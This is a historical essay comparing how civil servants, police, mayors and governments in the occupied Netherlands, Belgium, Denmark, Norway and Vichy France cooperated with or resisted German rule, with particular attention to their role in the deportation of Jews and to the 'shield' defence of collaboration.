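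The secretaries-general also disagreed about whom they worked for. Koopmans (1969), in *Bureaucratisch gedrag in een ministerloos tijdperk* ("bureaucratic behaviour in an age without ministers"), reconstructs their legal position from the records of a post-war parliamentary inquiry. Until 29 May they answered to the Dutch commander-in-chief, General Winkelman. Then Hitler's Reich Commissioner, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, took over and treated them as department heads under his orders. In June he authorised them to issue regulations with the force of law, though in practice the Germans had to approve each one first. One secretary-general believed he still exercised the authority of his minister in London. Another thought Dutch officials had temporarily become German ones. A third held that he served both the occupier and the Netherlands, but refused to equate the Netherlands with the government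 in London.

Koopmans found no sign that the secretaries-general ever discussed whose authority they held, although they met regularly as a college. According to the archive description in the Nationaal Archief's *College van Secretarissen-Generaal*, they used the college between 1940 and 1943 to agree on a common position towards the Germans. Evidently they could agree on replies to particular demands without settling that question. But an official who does not know whose authority he holds cannot easily tell when an order exceeds it.

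Officials could also almost always justify staying under the test in the instructions. An official who considered resigning was in effect comparing himself with his successor, and an NSB member replaced nearly every senior official who left. By that comparison, staying was better for the population almost regardless of what the Germans had just demanded. The test also covered the whole population of nine million, and most early measures hurt only a small number of them. A secretary-general who weighed the country's food supply against the dismissal of its Jewish civil servants could decide each time that he should stay. Nobody could overrule him, because parliament no longer met and the ministers were in London.

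The Dutch and Belgian secretaries-general might have stopped cooperating when the first anti-Jewish decrees came. Griffioen and Zeller record that they objected at first, citing their constitutions and the Hague Convention, but gave way under German pressure. Seyss-Inquart initially replaced only a few senior Dutch officials, according to Joods Monument's *Civil administration*. After February 1941, however, most of those who dealt directly with the Germans resigned or lost their posts, and he appointed pro-German successors. These officials did have limits, but none of them gave the persecution of the Jews as the reason for leaving.

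Karel Frederiks, the secretary-general of the Interior, was one of the last prewar secretaries-general still in office. In March 1942 Hanns Rauter, the head of the SS and police in the Netherlands, told him that Dutch Jews no longer came under the Dutch civil service and that the Germans would tolerate no more interventions on their behalf. Frederiks protested in private but stayed. He could still justify this to himself as a way to protect everyone else, though it no longer allowed him to protect Dutch Jews.

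### Work in Germany

Some officials took up their new duties with an energy that fear of an NSB successor does not explain. Koopmans studied the Ministry of Social Affairs, where civil servants in the 1930s dealt with more than 400,000 unemployed people under governments that would not pay for a remedy. They had drafted plans for stronger labour exchanges and better social insurance, but most had not been adopted. After May 1940 a secretary-general could put such a plan into effect with his signature. The official who led the ministry from August called this a fine opportunity to improve social legislation without a minister or parliament that might disagree.

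The occupier's and the ministry's aims overlapped most on labour. In 1938 the Dutch government had ruled that jobs in Germany counted as suitable work for certain groups, beginning with peat workers in the province of Drenthe, so an unemployed man who refused one could lose his benefit. When war began in September 1939, the minister withdrew this rule orally and in confidence, to avoid embarrassing a neutral country. His secretary-general never heard of the withdrawal, and on 25 June 1940 he issued a circular that classed work in Germany as suitable for the unemployed in general. The officials who knew about the minister's decision thought it wiser not to mention it.

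Many local councils obstructed the policy, and charities supported the families of men who refused to go. The ministry told them to give no help and to keep politics out of job placement. In November 1940 it ordered officials to withhold the ration cards of men who had run away from their jobs in Germany. The director-general in charge of food supply objected that rationing was outside the ministry's remit and should not serve as a punishment, and two months later the ministry withdrew the order. A senior official could block a measure and keep his post, at least at this stage.

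The Germans also won concessions by threatening to do the work themselves. They wanted to centralise the labour exchanges completely. The secretary-general at first called this undesirable and un-Dutch, although some of his main advisers agreed with the Germans. He later gave in, partly to avoid conflict and partly to stop the Germans from carrying out the reorganisation on their own. Such a threat takes an occupier little effort. When an official carried out a measure to keep it under Dutch control, the Germans got the use of Dutch staff and files and didn't have to find their own people.

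Much of this legislation outlasted the occupation. Van Setten counted 399 occupation measures still in force in 1951, and the Netherlands converted most of them into ordinary law over the next twenty years. They included a progressive income tax and protection for tenants. Van Setten did not study officials' part in the persecution of the Jews, but he argues that this useful, ordinary work made a criminal regime look more or less reasonable. The work must also have made the officials' test harder to apply, since they could point to real benefits for the population.

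### Belgium's secretaries-general

Belgium improvised an arrangement similar to the Dutch one. On 10 May 1940, the day of the invasion, parliament passed a law to preserve continuity by letting officials exercise the powers of superiors whom the war had cut off. Van den Wijngaert writes in *De politiek van het minste kwaad* ("the politics of the lesser evil") that probably no member of parliament suspected the law would become the basis for government by civil servants. The ministers left in haste and many officials abandoned their posts. The same historian writes in *Bijdragen en Mededelingen betreffende de Geschiedenis der Nederlanden* that the secretaries-general were in touch with German officers before the Belgian army surrendered on 28 May.

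The German army administered Belgium under General Alexander von Falkenhausen, and Eggert Reeder headed his administrative staff. Reeder supervised an existing bureaucracy but also changed its membership. *De personeelspolitiek van de Militärverwaltung te Brussel* (Dejonghe, 1972) draws on a long letter Reeder wrote to the chairman of the secretaries-general on 1 August 1940, which dealt with the regrouping of central services and the removal of three secretaries-general. In March 1941 a German order retired officials over the age of sixty, which vacated many town halls. From that spring Gérard Romsée, a Flemish nationalist whom the Germans had backed for the post, ran the Interior ministry and filled many of the vacancies with supporters of the occupier.

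The question that the Dutch secretaries-general had avoided became a public dispute in Belgium. During the last years of the occupation, senior judges systematically challenged the power of the secretaries-general to make law, while appeals from the government in London weakened their moral authority. Van den Wijngaert writes that the committee ended in a dangerous paralysis. The judges thus imposed a limit that the administration had not set for itself, but they did so late, when many people already expected Germany to lose.

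### Denmark's bargain

Danish officials had the backing of their own government until August 1943. The government promised to protect the German forces' interests, and in return Germany left it a large degree of sovereignty. Jensen's *Wie die Made im Speck?* follows this exchange in Esbjerg, a port of about 32,500 people that had 3,000 to 4,000 German soldiers for most of the occupation. The title, "like a maggot in bacon", is a German expression for living in comfort. The town's Gestapo chief used it to describe his colleagues' first impression of Esbjerg.

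On the morning of the invasion, the German consul general asked the police chief, Børge Hebo, to help him seize the archives of the British and French consuls. Hebo said he had to consult the Ministry of Justice. He then refused, because the note Germany had delivered to the Danish government that morning did not provide for such help. The consul accepted this. In early 1942 the German army wanted to open a school for coastal artillery on the nearby island of Fanø, but a German report concluded that it could not. The agreement with Denmark ruled out military schools, and daily firing out to sea would have disturbed fishing and reduced fish exports to Germany.

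The Germans kept such promises partly because Denmark was useful to them as it was. Many Danes also had reason to preserve the arrangement. Average incomes in Esbjerg rose by 132 per cent between 1939 and 1943, compared with 50 per cent in the country as a whole.

In exchange, the Danish police had to pursue the occupier's enemies. As a rule, only the Danish police acted against Danish citizens who harmed the German forces, and they could keep this jurisdiction only by taking spying and sabotage seriously. Nobody had written down exactly where Danish powers ended and German ones began, so Hebo had to negotiate case by case. Jensen describes German commanders who grew increasingly frustrated with Hebo's evasive replies to their complaints about the population. But the commanders had reason to be patient, because they too were unsure of their powers and did not want the Danes to notice.

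A strike in Esbjerg in August 1943 set off a wave of strikes across Denmark, and the government resigned. The permanent secretaries then ran the ministries without a cabinet, much as Dutch officials had done since 1940. The Gestapo began work in Denmark in September. Even so, Jensen sees no real break in the policy of cooperation. She cites Henrik Lundtofte's study of the Gestapo, which found that the surviving arrangements helped keep the Gestapo's conduct moderate by the standards of other occupied countries. But German rule became harsher after the resignation, so three years of bargaining had not secured a lasting settlement.

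### Norway's party government

Germany tried a different method in Norway. Josef Terboven became Reich Commissioner on 24 April 1940, and on 25 September new councillors of state took over the ministries, as Archontology's *Norway* records. Most of them belonged to Nasjonal Samling, Vidkun Quisling's small fascist party. Quisling became minister-president in February 1942, which raised hopes among collaborators in other occupied countries, according to EHNE.

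Within days his government created a compulsory union for teachers and a compulsory youth service, both on Nazi lines. At least 8,000 teachers, a clear majority of the profession, wrote to refuse membership. In March the police arrested about a thousand of them and sent roughly half to forced labour near Kirkenes, in the Arctic. Most of the other teachers still refused to join. The government gave up the union, and the surviving prisoners were home by November. All the state church's bishops resigned their offices in February. About nine in ten pastors followed at Easter, but they went on serving their congregations without state pay.

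These refusals fit the prediction that resignations would cluster around sudden, visible demands. Norwegian civil servants had kept most of the administration working for two years under a government that few of them wanted. The teachers and clergy then acted within a few weeks of each other over a matter central to their work. There were also too many of them to punish, and Quisling's party was too small to staff thousands of classrooms. The threat of being replaced by a Nazi, which had kept many Dutch officials in their posts, therefore did little to deter them.

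The refusals did little harm to the German war effort, though, because it relied on the railways and the police, which kept working, and not on sermons or school lessons. A profession could successfully defend its independence while another part of the same state carried out German orders. That same autumn, Norwegian police made most of the arrests of the country's Jews. Of about 1,400 Jews in Norway, 741 died after deportation, according to Statistics Norway.

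### Mayors and information

Mayors had to face the people who received the ministries' orders. *Mayoral Collaboration under Nazi Occupation in Belgium, the Netherlands and France, 1938-46*, by the Belgian historian Nico Wouters (2016), uses new archival data on local government to compare mayors in Belgium, the Netherlands and the two northernmost departments of France. It covers food supply, forced labour, policing, the persecution of the Jews and the later purges.

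In the first year the three systems differed greatly. Power in Belgium fragmented, and the Germans intervened heavily in local affairs. In northern France the prefects, who represented the central state, kept a firm hold on the mayors. The Germans respected this autonomy because it served them well, for instance in repressing communists. Wouters thinks that most of the contrast came from unforeseen events after 10 May 1940, rather than from an old French tradition of strong administration and an old Belgian one of weak administration. This makes the cases more useful to learn from, because it means that a country's political culture did not fix the form of its occupation in advance.

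Much of the contact between mayors and the Germans consisted of reports, letters and answers to enquiries. Some exchange of information is unavoidable in any occupied country, because an occupier can't supervise a town hall without knowing what the town hall is doing. But it is hard to separate this from denunciation, which courts punished after the war. A mayor who reports that a factory is short of twelve men is doing routine work, but if he adds the men's names and home addresses, the police can find them. Wouters uses these exchanges to see how much room to act each mayor had and whether he used it.

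He applies the same approach to Nazi mayors in Belgium and the Netherlands. They had a rather weak grip on the administration, but they could do serious harm by passing on sensitive information about local people. This took willingness more than competence, so an occupier that wanted names could use a poor administrator who would supply them, even if it had reason to keep an experienced mayor of the old type for work such as repairing roads.

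The national differences began to fade around the winter of 1942–43. Central authorities lost legitimacy in all three countries, and mayors turned back towards their own communities. Many decided together to put local interests first, and counteracted central policies fairly effectively. Even the tightly organised French prefectoral system turned out to have little real power. By 1944, Wouters writes, hundreds of small "local states" were keeping Belgian government going, often in cooperation with the resistance. The Netherlands changed most slowly, because some Dutch mayors stayed rigidly obedient for a surprisingly long time.

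That winter was the turning point of the war, so the change fits a model in which officials serve as long as they expect the occupier to win. Unlike the officials in the model, the mayors stayed in office and worked for the other side instead of resigning. This is worse for an occupier than a resignation, because the occupier keeps paying and trusting a man who has changed sides.

German demands had changed along with expectations. In the autumn of 1942 Germany began to conscript Belgian and French workers for its factories, which turned many families against the authorities who drew up the lists. In the Netherlands the large increase in forced labour came in the spring of 1943. If news from the front had been the whole cause, Dutch mayors should have shifted at about the same time as the others, since they heard the same news. They shifted later, which suggests that German demands also mattered,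 though three countries are too few to separate the two causes with any confidence.

### The deportation of the Jews

About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with two fifths in Belgium and one quarter in France. Bakker, in *Boekhouders van de Holocaust* ("bookkeepers of the Holocaust"), puts the Dutch death toll at 102,000, proportionally the highest in occupied Western Europe. Historians call this high death rate the Dutch paradox, because the country had no reputation for antisemitism. Bakker documents how officials of every kind took part, from population registrars and policemen to railway staff and judges.

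The existence of a register cannot explain the gap, because authorities registered Jews in Belgium and France too, and French police used such lists in the Paris round-up of July 1942. The quality of the Dutch register may have contributed, since Dutch administration was thorough. A wartime report on the compulsory registration of 1941, reprinted by Lernen aus der Geschichte, counted 139,787 Jews and another 19,828 people whom the Nazis classed as partly Jewish.

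Arrests by the regular native police are easier to measure. The figures below come from Griffioen and Zeller, except for the French percentages and the last column, which are calculated from their numbers.

| Country | Jewish population | Deported or killed | Taken by native regular police | The same, as a share of all Jews | Taken in other ways, as a share of all Jews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
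| Netherlands | 140,000 | 107,000 | 26,000 | 19% | 58% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 25,000 | 4,300 | 7% | 31% |
| France | 320,000 | 80,000 | 49,000 | 15% | 10% |

The French police figure includes people who died in internment camps under French administration. Regular police account for about 12 points of the 38-percentage-point gap between the Netherlands and Belgium, or nearly a third, which is the share Griffioen and Zeller attribute to them. They account for only 3 points of the 51-point gap between the Netherlands and France. French police seized a larger share of their country's victims than Dutch police did, but a far smaller share of France's Jews died.

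This count misses some of what Dutch officials contributed. In the spring of 1942, local officials helped send unemployed Jewish men to labour camps in the north and east of the country. That October, on Rauter's orders, the Germans emptied the camps and seized the men's families as well, more than 12,000 people in all. Most of them do not appear in the column for regular police, but the Germans could take them so quickly because Dutch officials had already helped gather the men in camps.

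The count may also overstate how much depended on native policemen. Rauter had reorganised the Dutch police so that they answered to him, so their obedience in 1942 was partly a result of German control. In September he used them to fetch people from their homes in the evenings. After a few weeks the regular police grew reluctant, but special units of Dutch Nazis took over and the deportations continued. A refusal by the regular police would have slowed the Germans, but the number of lives saved would have depended on how quickly the Germans could find replacements.

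Griffioen and Zeller give more weight to the freedom of the German security police. In the Netherlands the SS and the Nazi party dominated the occupation government from the start. In Belgium the military administration wanted to avoid unrest and secured a temporary exemption for the roughly 4,000 Jews with Belgian citizenship. In France the German police needed French cooperation against the resistance and did not want to endanger it. When the Vichy government stopped large-scale arrests in September 1942, the German police backed down, and thirty trains Germany had made available for October went unused. Belgium's train shortage began only after arrests had fallen, so transport explains little of the difference.

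German methods also differed between the Netherlands and Belgium. In February 1941 German police publicly and brutally seized more than 400 young Jewish men in Amsterdam, and a general strike followed. The Germans put it down, but they concluded that open violence against Dutch Jews could cause unrest and economic damage. From 1942 they relied more on written summonses, threats and temporary exemptions. At the peak, in December 1942, 46,000 people held exemptions through the Jewish Council, which the Germans had set up in Amsterdam and closely controlled. Many of them stayed at their registered addresses because the exemption gave them a legal reason to hope, and the Germans then cancelled most of the exemptions in stages. In Belgium, violent round-ups in August and September 1942 drove the remaining Jews into hiding early. The Amsterdam strike, though brave, may have led the Germans to adopt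 a quieter method that worked better.

Hiding was also easier in Belgium. More than 90 per cent of the Jews there were immigrants or refugees, and many belonged to political organisations that built an underground network with the Belgian resistance. Most Dutch Jews came from families that had been citizens for generations, and they were more inclined to rely on legal protection. Many non-Jews also went underground to avoid forced labour in Germany, and the networks that formed to hide them could shelter Jews too. Belgium had such networks about eight months before the Netherlands, and in those months the Germans deported tens of thousands of people from the Netherlands.

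The comparison bears directly on the shield argument for staying in office. In *Collaboreren op niveau*, the Dutch sociologist Cornelis Lammers compared occupations in which the Germans dealt with a government, with top civil servants and business leaders, or only with local officials. He concluded that, other things being equal, both sides gain more or suffer less when they deal with each other at a higher level, although the political and moral risks for the occupied may also grow.

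The death rates roughly follow this pattern. Denmark, which kept its government longest, lost 77 of its 5,600 Jews, while the Netherlands, which had only its secretaries-general, lost about three quarters. But the countries also differed in other important ways. Most Danish Jews escaped by boat to neutral Sweden in October 1943, a route Jews in Amsterdam did not have, and the Danish cabinet had already resigned by then. The French government halted the arrests in the autumn of 1942, but it had made many of them possible that summer, and it had offered up foreign Jews to keep control of its own police.

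The shield argument is weakest for the Dutch civil service. A government could refuse a demand and make the Germans decide whether overruling it was worth the trouble. Frederiks and his colleagues could do little to resist except stop working, and they did not do so over the treatment of the Jews. The registers were complete by the time Rauter excluded these officials from Jewish affairs in March 1942, and their subordinates continued to carry out the anti-Jewish measures.

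## The Vichy government and the French civil service

Unlike the Netherlands, France still had a government that could refuse German demands, and in 1940 that government held assets Germany badly wanted to keep out of the war. Its leaders seldom refused anything in the first two years, and they sometimes offered help that Germany had not requested.

### The armistice bargain

France had no plan for defeat like the Dutch instructions of 1937. In June 1940 its prime minister, Paul Reynaud, still wanted to follow the Dutch example by having the army surrender in France while the government carried on the war from North Africa with the navy and the colonies. *Initial Choices and Conditions* describes how he lost the argument. General Maxime Weygand, the commander-in-chief, had refused to hold back any forces for a retreat to North Africa, and he thought it dishonourable for the army to surrender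 alone. When Reynaud cited Queen Wilhelmina, Weygand replied that she represented a dynasty, while the Republic had gone through a hundred prime ministers in seventy years. On 16 June Pétain, then vice-premier, told the cabinet that leaving the country would be desertion. Reynaud resigned that day, and Pétain replaced him and asked for terms.

Reynaud's plan still influenced those terms, because the French could return to it if Germany asked for too much. Hitler therefore left the south-eastern two-fifths of France unoccupied and made no claim at that point to the fleet or any colony. The French government officially stayed sovereign in the occupied zone, apart from Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany annexed in practice. No other defeated country received such an arrangement during the war.

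In return, Germany could govern through the French state. The armistice obliged French officials in the occupied three-fifths of the country to follow German orders, so a prefect in Rouen or Bordeaux had instructions from his own government to cooperate with the enemy.

France's main bargaining power was its threat to send its fleet and empire back into the war, but it could do so only once, and Germany would then occupy the whole country. Germany could apply pressure by degrees. It charged France for the upkeep of the occupying army, and it could close the demarcation line between the zones to goods, mail and officials. It also held nearly two million French prisoners of war, whom Encyclopedia.pub describes as hostages for French good behaviour. Germany mostly made small demands, which a French government unwilling to carry out its one large threat had few ways to resist.

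### Why Pétain's course looked patriotic

The National Assembly met in the casino at Vichy on 10 July 1940 and voted for Pétain by 569 to 80, with 17 abstentions. The Communists were absent because the government had banned their party in 1939. More than two dozen other members had sailed for North Africa on the liner *Massilia*, hoping to fight on, and the authorities there had detained them. The assembly still had many left-wing members, because the left-wing Popular Front had won the 1936 election to its lower house, and most of the Socialists present voted for Pétain.

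Millions of refugees were still on the roads that summer, and the armistice let them go home. Many people also remembered how many had died to win the war in 1918. To them, a leader who stayed and shared the country's suffering looked more patriotic than one who left. Admiral François Darlan, the head of the navy, called the *Massilia* passengers cowards who were saving their own skins, although he had arranged their voyage himself. On 3 July, the British attacked a French squadron at Mers el-Kebir in Algeria to keep the Germans from taking it, and killed almost 1,300 French sailors. The attack made it easy to argue that France owed its former ally nothing.

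De Gaulle also appealed to honour and the higher interest of the country, but he expected a different outcome to the war. In a broadcast on 22 June he predicted a world war in which Germany's enemies would have the greater resources. If he was right, the armistice tied France to the losing side. Few people heard the broadcast, and even fewer agreed with it. Most French leaders believed Germany was about to win, in which case an early agreement might secure France a better place in the Europe that followed.

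### Offers that Germany had not demanded

For almost twenty years after 1954, the standard history of the regime was Robert Aron's *Histoire de Vichy*. Aron relied mainly on transcripts of the post-war trials, in which former ministers naturally blamed German pressure. With German archives captured by the Allies, the American historian Robert Paxton could compare what Germany asked for with what the French proposed. In a 2021 interview, Dawsey's *Confronting the Histories of Vichy and European Fascism*, he recalled finding that in 1940 the Germans were obsessed with military security and plunder but showed little interest in how Vichy ran French internal affairs.

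In *Vichy France*, he therefore reversed the usual account. "Collaboration was a French proposal that Hitler ultimately rejected," he wrote (quoted in Prinz, *Vor und nach Paxton*, 2007). Pétain had proposed a partnership, but Hitler preferred to take what he needed without promising anything. In May 1941 Darlan, by then head of the government, signed protocols that would have let German forces use bases in Syria, Tunisia and Senegal. He hoped for large political concessions in return but did not get them.

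The anti-Jewish laws are Paxton's clearest example. On 3 October 1940, without a German order, Vichy barred Jews from most of the civil service, the officer corps, teaching and the press. German officials at the time wanted to expel Jews from Germany into France, and they sent several trainloads into the unoccupied zone that October.

Paxton explained this behaviour by linking Vichy's hopes for a place in a German-led Europe to its national revolution, a programme that voters were unlikely to back in a free election. Vichy needed German tolerance to carry out this programme, so it had to keep making concessions, whereas a government that only wanted to survive the war could have done as little as possible. Its leaders also hoped that acting first would win back French authority in the occupied zone. Paxton concluded that antisemitic policy had the opposite effect and became one of the main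 channels for German influence over Vichy.

The government tried the same approach with reprisals. After a communist shot a German naval cadet in the Paris metro in August 1941, it set up special courts that could punish acts retroactively, hoping to forestall German executions. Within a week the Paris court had sentenced three communists to death for minor earlier offences. The Germans still shot 48 hostages in a single day that October.

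Later research has largely supported Paxton, and Farquet describes his book as the accepted key reference. But Prinz lists two weaknesses. Paxton inferred too much about ordinary people from the state's conduct, and the French archives later showed that a significant minority had rejected Vichy well before the winter of 1942–43. He also gave too little weight to German pressure. His case is therefore strongest for 1940, when Vichy legislated largely on its own initiative, and weaker for 1942, when German officials were making specific demands with deadlines.

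### Nationalism as a reason to collaborate

France in 1940 was highly nationalistic, yet its elites widely supported collaboration and most of its people went along with it. Many political scientists expect nationalists to resist a foreign occupier, but in their 2018 article, Kocher and colleagues use the French case to argue that nationalism does not determine how people respond to one. Political leaders have to connect nationalism to a course of action, and they choose one that also serves their other goals.

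Kocher and colleagues argue that right-wing nationalists in France expected Germany to win and saw a chance to suppress their opponents on the left. These nationalists believed that communists and supporters of the Popular Front had weakened the nation, so they could regard persecuting them under German protection as national recovery. The persecution also produced resistance by giving its victims a reason to fight. Since resisters and collaborators were both nationalists, nationalism cannot explain why a person chose one side or the other. Kocher and colleagues instead explain the choice by the course of the war and domestic political competition.

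Their argument fits Paxton's account of a government with its own programme, and it also explains why France did not change sides when it later had the chance. It explains less well the vote of 10 July that gave the government its powers. The Socialists who voted for Pétain were not trying to suppress the left, and Paxton found that the leading figures at Vichy came from across the Third Republic's political spectrum. Fear of disorder and the belief that Germany had won may have been reason enough for many who voted for him.

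The article covers only one country, so it can show that nationalism and collaboration are compatible but not how often they go together. Their compatibility is still a serious reason not to count on patriotism to stop people from working for an outside power. An occupier benefits greatly if one faction hates its domestic rivals more than it hates the occupier.

### Prefects and police

A prefect ran each of France's roughly ninety departments on behalf of the minister of the Interior. Vichy strengthened this system. It dismissed or retired many prefects it distrusted, replaced elected mayors in the larger towns with appointed ones, and in 1941 added regional prefects with authority over the police. In the occupied zone, a German field command operated alongside each prefecture. When it wanted horses, hay or labourers, it told the prefect, who divided the demand among the communes. French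 officials usually signed the notices posted at town halls, and the prefect sent gendarmes to any commune that fell short.

In January 1941 the government also began to require ministers and senior officials to swear personal loyalty to Pétain. It extended the oath to judges and the armed forces in August, and to other civil servants in October. Only one French judge, Paul Didier, refused, whereas the sudden demand that Norway's teachers join a compulsory union set off resignations. The oath probably met less resistance because French officials were swearing loyalty to a popular French head of state and did not feel that they were giving anything to Germany. An occupier that keeps a respected native leader in place can avoid making officials choose whether to serve it.

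According to Yad Vashem's *French Police*, all of France's roughly 100,000 police came under Vichy's authority, in both zones. There were about thirteen of them for each of the 7,400 German police in the country. Germany could not have replaced them, and at first it did not need to. *From Enthusiasm to Disenchantment* (2002), a study of the police under Vichy, finds that they welcomed the new regime. It promised them more resources, and its main enemies were communists and foreigners, whom the police already pursued. The period also brought lasting institutional gains. *Between yesterday occupied and tomorrow "liberated"* (Berlière, 2021) calls it decisive for the state control and centralisation of French policing.

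### Bousquet, Oberg and the Paris round-up

In the spring of 1942 the SS took over security in occupied France from the German army. Its new commander there, General Karl Oberg, had orders to deport Jews and suppress the resistance, and he needed French police for both. His French counterpart was René Bousquet, an ambitious former prefect in his early thirties. Pierre Laval had put Bousquet in charge of the national police after returning to head the government in April.

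Bousquet and Oberg met in Paris on 2 July with Helmut Knochen, the head of the German security police in France. Klarsfeld's *French Children of the Holocaust* describes the meeting from the German minutes. Bousquet had already proposed an agreement to protect the independence of his police, and Oberg said that he was still studying it. Bousquet then said his government's position was that French police would not carry out the coming arrests in the occupied zone, and would arrest only foreign Jews in the unoccupied zone. He added that "we have nothing against the arrests themselves", but that it would be embarrassing for French police to make them in Paris.

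This put Knochen in difficulty, because the raids required thousands of men and he had only a few hundred available. German police in the streets of Paris would also have angered the public. He answered by invoking Hitler's insistence on a final solution of the Jewish question. Bousquet gave way and agreed that French police would arrest foreign and stateless Jews in both zones, while the Germans would leave Jews with French citizenship alone for the time being.

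Before dawn on 16 July several thousand French policemen set out to arrest more than 27,000 people listed on index cards. Over two days they arrested 13,152, including more than 4,000 children. The Germans themselves made almost none of the arrests. The police took families to the Vélodrome d'Hiver, an indoor cycling track, and most of the others to the camp at Drancy, outside Paris. More people escaped than were caught, partly because some officers had warned them, according to Yad Vashem.

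The Germans had not at first asked for the youngest children. Earlier that month Laval had proposed deporting children under sixteen from the unoccupied zone with their parents, and said that those in the occupied zone did not interest him. In August French gendarmes separated many of the Paris children from their mothers. The Germans deported the mothers first and the children within weeks. That summer Vichy also handed over about 10,000 Jews from the unoccupied zone, which had no German garrison to enforce the demand. When arrests there fell short, Bousquet told the regional prefects to be harsher.

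Bousquet got his agreement with Oberg on 8 August 1942, after the main Paris raids. The French police would fight communists and saboteurs under their own commanders, and Oberg promised not to give them direct orders or take hostages from among the people they arrested. Six weeks later the Germans shot 116 hostages, many of whom French police had arrested. A second agreement extended the arrangement to the southern zone in April 1943.

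Bousquet had more leverage than the Germans in July because they could not carry out the raids without him. He used it to protect the independence of his police and, for a time, Jews with French citizenship, but not to prevent the raids. He could have stopped most of them by holding to his opening position at the meeting.

### Hunting German spies

While Vichy was offering to cooperate with Germany, its counter-intelligence services were arresting German agents. Between 1940 and 1942, the French arrested about 2,000 people for spying for Germany, according to Bowles's (2005) review of Simon Kitson's book *Vichy et la chasse aux espions nazis*. Kitson, a historian, reconstructed the services' work from French files that the Germans seized in 1943, the Soviet army took to Moscow, and Russia returned in the 1990s.

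Germany had sent spies because it did not trust Vichy, its intermediary. It wanted France to be too weak to return to the war but strong enough to suppress dissent, and it suspected Pétain of secretly working with the Allies. Between June 1940 and July 1941, it more than doubled its intelligence staff in the south. Its agents joined the French army, the police and even the units that guarded Pétain. At least 80 per cent of the agents arrested were French citizens. Some were separatists or fascists who thought Vichy too timid, but most wanted money, and a useful tip could earn them up to 30,000 francs.

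The French services were secretive and often brutal. The armistice forbade counter-espionage, so one branch worked from Marseille disguised as a rural engineering business. Its chief later said it had secretly killed about fifty people. Police officers tortured suspects. Germans were immune from prosecution, but the French could hold an important one in solitary confinement and move him from prison to prison. As a result, German officials sometimes took more than a year to identify him. Military courts recommended about 100 death sentences against French and Italian agents. Bowles puts the number carried out at about twenty in one passage and about forty in another.

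Former officers of these services later presented their work as part of the Resistance. Many did hate the Germans, and they usually ignored Allied spies who were working against Germany. But they arrested 177 British and Gaullist agents in 1941, and removed sensitive information about Vichy from the reports they sent to London. Kitson concludes that they did far more to defend Vichy's sovereignty than to help the Resistance, and so ended up supporting state collaboration.

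Vichy's interests as an intermediary also explain why it arrested German agents. If Germany could get information and services directly from individual French people, it would need Pétain's ministers less. Vichy could therefore be hostile to German agents and still help the German state. For Germany, this was an awkward form of the principal-agent problem, because the intermediary was locking up the people Germany had hired to check on it.

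### The decline after November 1942

On 8 November 1942 American and British forces landed in Morocco and Algeria. French forces there changed sides within days, and on 11 November German troops occupied southern France. Germany disbanded the small army that the armistice had allowed, and the French navy sank its own fleet at Toulon to keep the Germans from taking it. Vichy had now lost the colonies, the ships and the unoccupied zone. It could offer Germany only its administration, which Germany could use only as long as officials obeyed.

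The forced labour draft strained that obedience. In June 1942 Laval announced that Germany would release one prisoner of war for every three skilled workers who volunteered to work there. Too few volunteered, so in September he took powers to compel workers to go. In February 1943 the government conscripted whole age groups of young men. More than 600,000 French workers went to Germany under these measures, while hundreds of thousands of others evaded the draft, some by joining armed bands in the hills.

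The police had to find men who evaded the forced labour draft. *The Marseille police and the German forced labour draft (1943-1944)* (Kitson, 2009) describes widespread defiance by officers in that city. Many men joined the force simply to avoid being sent to Germany, and they must have been among the people least willing to enforce the draft on others.

The timing of the police's disillusionment suggests more than one cause. *From Enthusiasm to Disenchantment* places its start about two years into the regime, before or around the time of the Allied landings. The war was turning, and their targets had also changed. Officers who had arrested communists and foreigners without much hesitation were now looking for their neighbours' sons. Their reluctance eventually helped some Jews as well. Yad Vashem reports that the police stopped arresting Jews after the summer of 1943, and that the Gestapo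 took over the Drancy camp from French administrators. But French police still made a large round-up in Bordeaux in January 1944.

Germany responded in two ways. In September 1943 Albert Speer, its armaments minister, agreed with the French minister of industrial production that workers in selected factories would be exempt from the draft and produce for Germany in France. Germany got useful goods without having to hunt down workers. In policing, it turned to committed supporters. At the end of the year, under German pressure, Joseph Darnand, who led the Milice, a fascist militia that Vichy had founded, replaced Bousquet. The Germans now valued loyalty over ability, because capable officials had begun to refuse the most important orders.

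### Testing the shield argument

Lawyers for Pétain and Laval used the shield argument at their trials in 1945. In its best-known form, Pétain was the shield that protected France while de Gaulle was the sword that would free it. Horne's *The Paxton Revolution* cites a 1951 book by Sisley Huddleston that presented Pétain as a deliberate barrier against the Germans and even his meeting with Hitler as a manoeuvre. Paxton found no evidence of such a double game and concluded that Vichy had not been a lesser evil. The regime still has defenders in French politics, as Jacobin's *France's Pro-Nazi Vichy Regime Still Has Defenders* (2021) shows.

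France at first paid Germany 400 million francs a day for the occupation. Germany reduced this to 300 million in 1941 and raised it to 500 million after it occupied the south. About a million French prisoners of war remained in Germany until 1945. Some 76,000 Jews were deported from France, most of them in 1942, when French police cooperated most fully. The argument's defenders claim only that France would have lost even more without Vichy, so these losses, though very large, do not refute it by themselves.

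The best evidence for the claim that Vichy shielded Jews is the difference between French and foreign Jews. The Germans deported roughly one in eight Jews with French citizenship and about four in ten of the others. Vichy bargained for this distinction, which probably saved lives among French citizens. But foreign Jews were also poorer, easier to identify and less likely to have relatives in the countryside, so some difference would have existed anyway. Vichy also obtained the concession by sending its own police to arrest foreign Jews, so it did not shield them at all.

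A better test is to look at what happened when Vichy did refuse or defy Germany.

| Date | What Vichy did | How Germany reacted |
|---|---|---|
| October 1940 | Protested when Germany expelled Jews into France | Stopped the expulsions |
| December 1940 | Dismissed and arrested Laval, whom Germany favoured | Secured his release and restricted traffic across the demarcation line |
| September 1942 | Stopped large-scale arrests of Jews, after bishops protested | Dropped its plans for October |
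| August 1943 | Refused to strip recently naturalised Jews of their citizenship | Relied more on its own police, who arrested fewer people than the French had in 1942 |

Germany retaliated when Vichy removed a politician the Germans relied on, but not when Vichy refused to help persecute the Jews. This suggests that the Germans cared more about having a dependable partner than about any single demand, and that Vichy could have refused more often than it did.

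A defender can reply that these refusals worked only because Vichy cooperated in so much else. If it had refused everything, Germany might have put the Paris fascists in power or governed France as it governed Poland. Darnand's appointment shows that this danger was real. But Germany turned to him only late in the occupation, and in July 1942 it lacked the police to replace Bousquet's men and wanted their help against the resistance. The threat of harsher rule may explain why Vichy did not break with Germany altogether, but it does not explain why Bousquet gave way where the Germans depended on him most.

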